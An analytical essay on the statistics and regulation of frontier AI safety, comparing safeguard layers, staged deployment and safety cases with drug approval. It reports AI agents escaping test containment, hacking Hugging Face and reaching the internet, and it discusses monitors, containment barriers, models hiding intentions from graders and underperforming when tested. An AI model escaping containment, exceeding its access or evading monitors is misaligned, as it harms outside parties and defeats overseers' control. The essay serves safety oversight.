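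Developers already treat harms that can't be undone separately. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to dangerous abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework itself requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". These rules depend on what a model could do, so OpenAI can apply them before it has statistics on how often the model causes harm.

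The F-1's engineers could multiply two modest bounds to get a much stronger one, and AI developers can try the same with layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such layers, including secure test environments and monitoring, which are meant to limit the harm if one fails. Suppose testers try 300 dangerous actions against each of three layers, and every layer stops all 300. For each layer, they can then be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the layers fail independently, fewer than one action in a million will get past all three, with about 86% confidence overall. Testing the three together would take about three million attempts to establish a similar bound.

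But if one action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three layers share, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher. There is also a 41% chance that none of the 900 tests would include such an action. Relying on the calculation therefore requires a reason to think that the layers fail separately. Engineers can often give one for a valve and a steel wall, but it is harder to give one for an AI model monitored by another AI model, especially if the same company trained both.

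### When the trial does the harm

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing models step by step "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this lets the company learn from real use and gives society time to adapt. Under the process OpenAI described in November 2026, a model moves from closed research environments to practical work by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review before each move. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout.

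Suppose 10,000 people each use a new model 20 times a day for two weeks. If none of these 2.8 million uses goes wrong, the failure rate is probably below about one in a million. A rate of one in a million would still mean roughly 1,000 failures a day after a full release. The first users may also differ from later ones. De Mooy notes that nobody has published how the organisations with early access to American models were chosen.

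Deploying a model in small stages does reveal problems. OpenAI found misbehaviour when its employees used one model on long tasks, and then replayed a small set of those sessions with new monitoring. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

But staged exposure limits harm only if the harm is confined to the people exposed at each stage. The antibody trial in London could injure only people who received the antibody. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own through software tools, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had zero exposure at the time by the usual measure,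 which is the number of outside users.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the hack made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were too weak. It says Anthropic has also faced scrutiny over agents that went beyond their guidelines. Dagens PS's *Kravet från Anthropic* reports that agents at several AI companies got past internal barriers in 2026 and reached the open internet.

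OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before July the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which models used tools. Afterwards, for its more capable models, it extended monitoring to all such tests and to all reinforcement learning that involves tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

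IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI also had a system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the possible delay therefore comes before anyone gives the order. Whether an hour is short enough depends on how much damage an agent can do in that time, and a fast agent might do a lot.

On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access despite the stronger isolation that OpenAI had described about a month earlier. OpenAI noticed the breach and stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, but the breach suggests that the margin was still too small.

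Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face did not agree to take a risk. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Sean Heelan's argument that AI companies should train this way only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. He thinks the case is very different if the damage has no clear limit, because compensation would not solve the problem.

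### Seven weeks in the lead

Among new drugs that needed a safety action, half got their first within 4.2 years of approval. AI developers replace their models much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. A period of 4.2 years is about 31 times as long, so if a harm took that long to find, dozens of other models might have led by then.

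People keep using a model after it loses the lead, so its working life is longer than seven weeks. Heavy use makes some harms visible quickly. At a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion uses would occur about 49 times in seven weeks. The difficulty is with failures that nobody recognises at once, such as a flaw that a model leaves in a program and criminals discover a year later.

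The models are also improving faster, so failure rates measured on old ones go out of date sooner. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

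Developers could wait longer between models, but they would risk falling behind rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays in the lead. OpenAI has argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without losing ground.

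### Approval before release

Drug regulators solved a similar competition problem by making every manufacturer test its drugs. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes the same for frontier models. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, let a regulator audit their evidence, and report harms found after release.

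Her best example is Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide in 1960. Kelsey did not know that it caused birth defects, but she had seen reports of nerve problems in long-term users and judged that the company had not provided adequate evidence of safety. Because the company had to prove its case, Kelsey could protect people from a harm that nobody had predicted. An AI regulator with the same power could refuse a model without a theory of how it might fail.

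The same power can keep out good products. Javorsky reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames this partly on regulators, who have more incentive to avoid approving a bad drug than to take a risk on a good one. The cost of approval also drives out small companies, and she warns against making small AI companies more dependent on large ones.

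It is also unclear what an AI regulator would approve. A pill contains the same molecule for every patient. An AI product, by contrast, may combine several models with other software, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that its risks depend on the software and the computing power as well as on the models. They also expect that rules identifying dangerous models by features such as the computing power used in training will quickly become outdated. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers.

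The July incident strengthens their case, because a regulator who only approved releases would have acted too late. American drug law addresses this problem by requiring companies to submit their plans to the FDA before they first give a new drug to people. The agency then has 30 days to stop the trial. An equivalent rule for AI would apply before a developer tested a model whose failures could affect people outside the company.

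Most recent American proposals would not give a regulator the FDA's power to refuse approval. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but said the evaluators should not approve or block releases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, as Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports.

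Dagens PS, citing Politico, reports that under Anthropic's draft law only a federal court could stop a model's release. The government would have to show an acute risk that at least 50 people would die or be seriously hurt, or that damage would exceed a billion dollars. The risk would also have to involve biological weapons, a serious cyberattack or loss of control over the model. Outside evaluators, paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to report an acute danger.

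This reverses the burden of proof in Kelsey's case. If nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, the FDA's rule keeps the product off the market, while Anthropic's allows its release. A court could act on clear evidence that a model had nearly caused a disaster, but it would have little basis for acting if the evidence was thin.

Independent testing is another difficulty. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts FDA-supervised drug trials with AI tests that companies run in private. She reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, so a regulator might struggle to check their work. De Mooy accepts that the American government may have to keep some of its tests secret, but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has done with export controls on encryption.

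Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, developers would show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower values are better.

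Perplexity would give regulators a measure of a model's ability but not its safety, since two models with the same score may behave very differently. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the company's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

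### A safety case for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, had already argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results that a grader judges to be good. OpenAI would like the documentation to become a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

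The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical measures under alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that agents cannot alter. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress when the rate reaches set levels. Automatic graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

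Several senior managers would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would need to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects.

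Buhl and colleagues had already proposed safety cases for developing models as well as for deploying them, and the AI Security Institute defines a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that most safety cases for AI begin too late, but it covers only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms a decision managers have already made. A veto guards against this only if the managers who hold it are willing to use it.

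thezvi thinks the full list would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to count an incident whenever a model attempts or intends something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up.

### What would count as evidence for severe harms

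Counting attempts would also give developers more data. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden once in 10,000 sessions, and safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. Three million sessions would contain about 300 attempts but only about three breaches. If a new training method halved the number of attempts, the drop from 300 to 150 would be unmistakable, while a drop from three breaches to one or two could easily be chance. Developers could also learn from attempts before anyone is hurt, provided the attempts they catch resemble the ones they miss.

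They could test whether layers of safeguards fail independently by switching off one layer at a time in a sealed environment and recording which attacks get through. If the same attacks defeat every layer, multiplying the layers' failure rates is a mistake.

Two independent teams of attackers could also estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the weaknesses the second team found, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. If only 2 weaknesses appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 150, with 117 undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find, and those may be the most dangerous.

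Developers who release models in stages could publish the stage at which they found each serious problem. If employees keep finding serious problems that went unnoticed in the research stage, outside users will probably find some that the employees missed. If nothing serious turned up in the later stages over several generations of models, and outsiders could check the records, there would be more reason to trust the earlier stages.

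None of this would directly measure the chance of an irreversible disaster. To guard against one, developers would need barriers that hold however the model behaves, such as OpenAI's policy of training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It could test for a safety margin by giving the attackers advantages that a model in training would lack, such as the design of the barriers and much more time. A barrier that withstood them would probably withstand the same model without those advantages, just as a boiler that holds above its working pressure should hold at that pressure. But the next model may be a better attacker, and a model that detects the test may perform below its ability.
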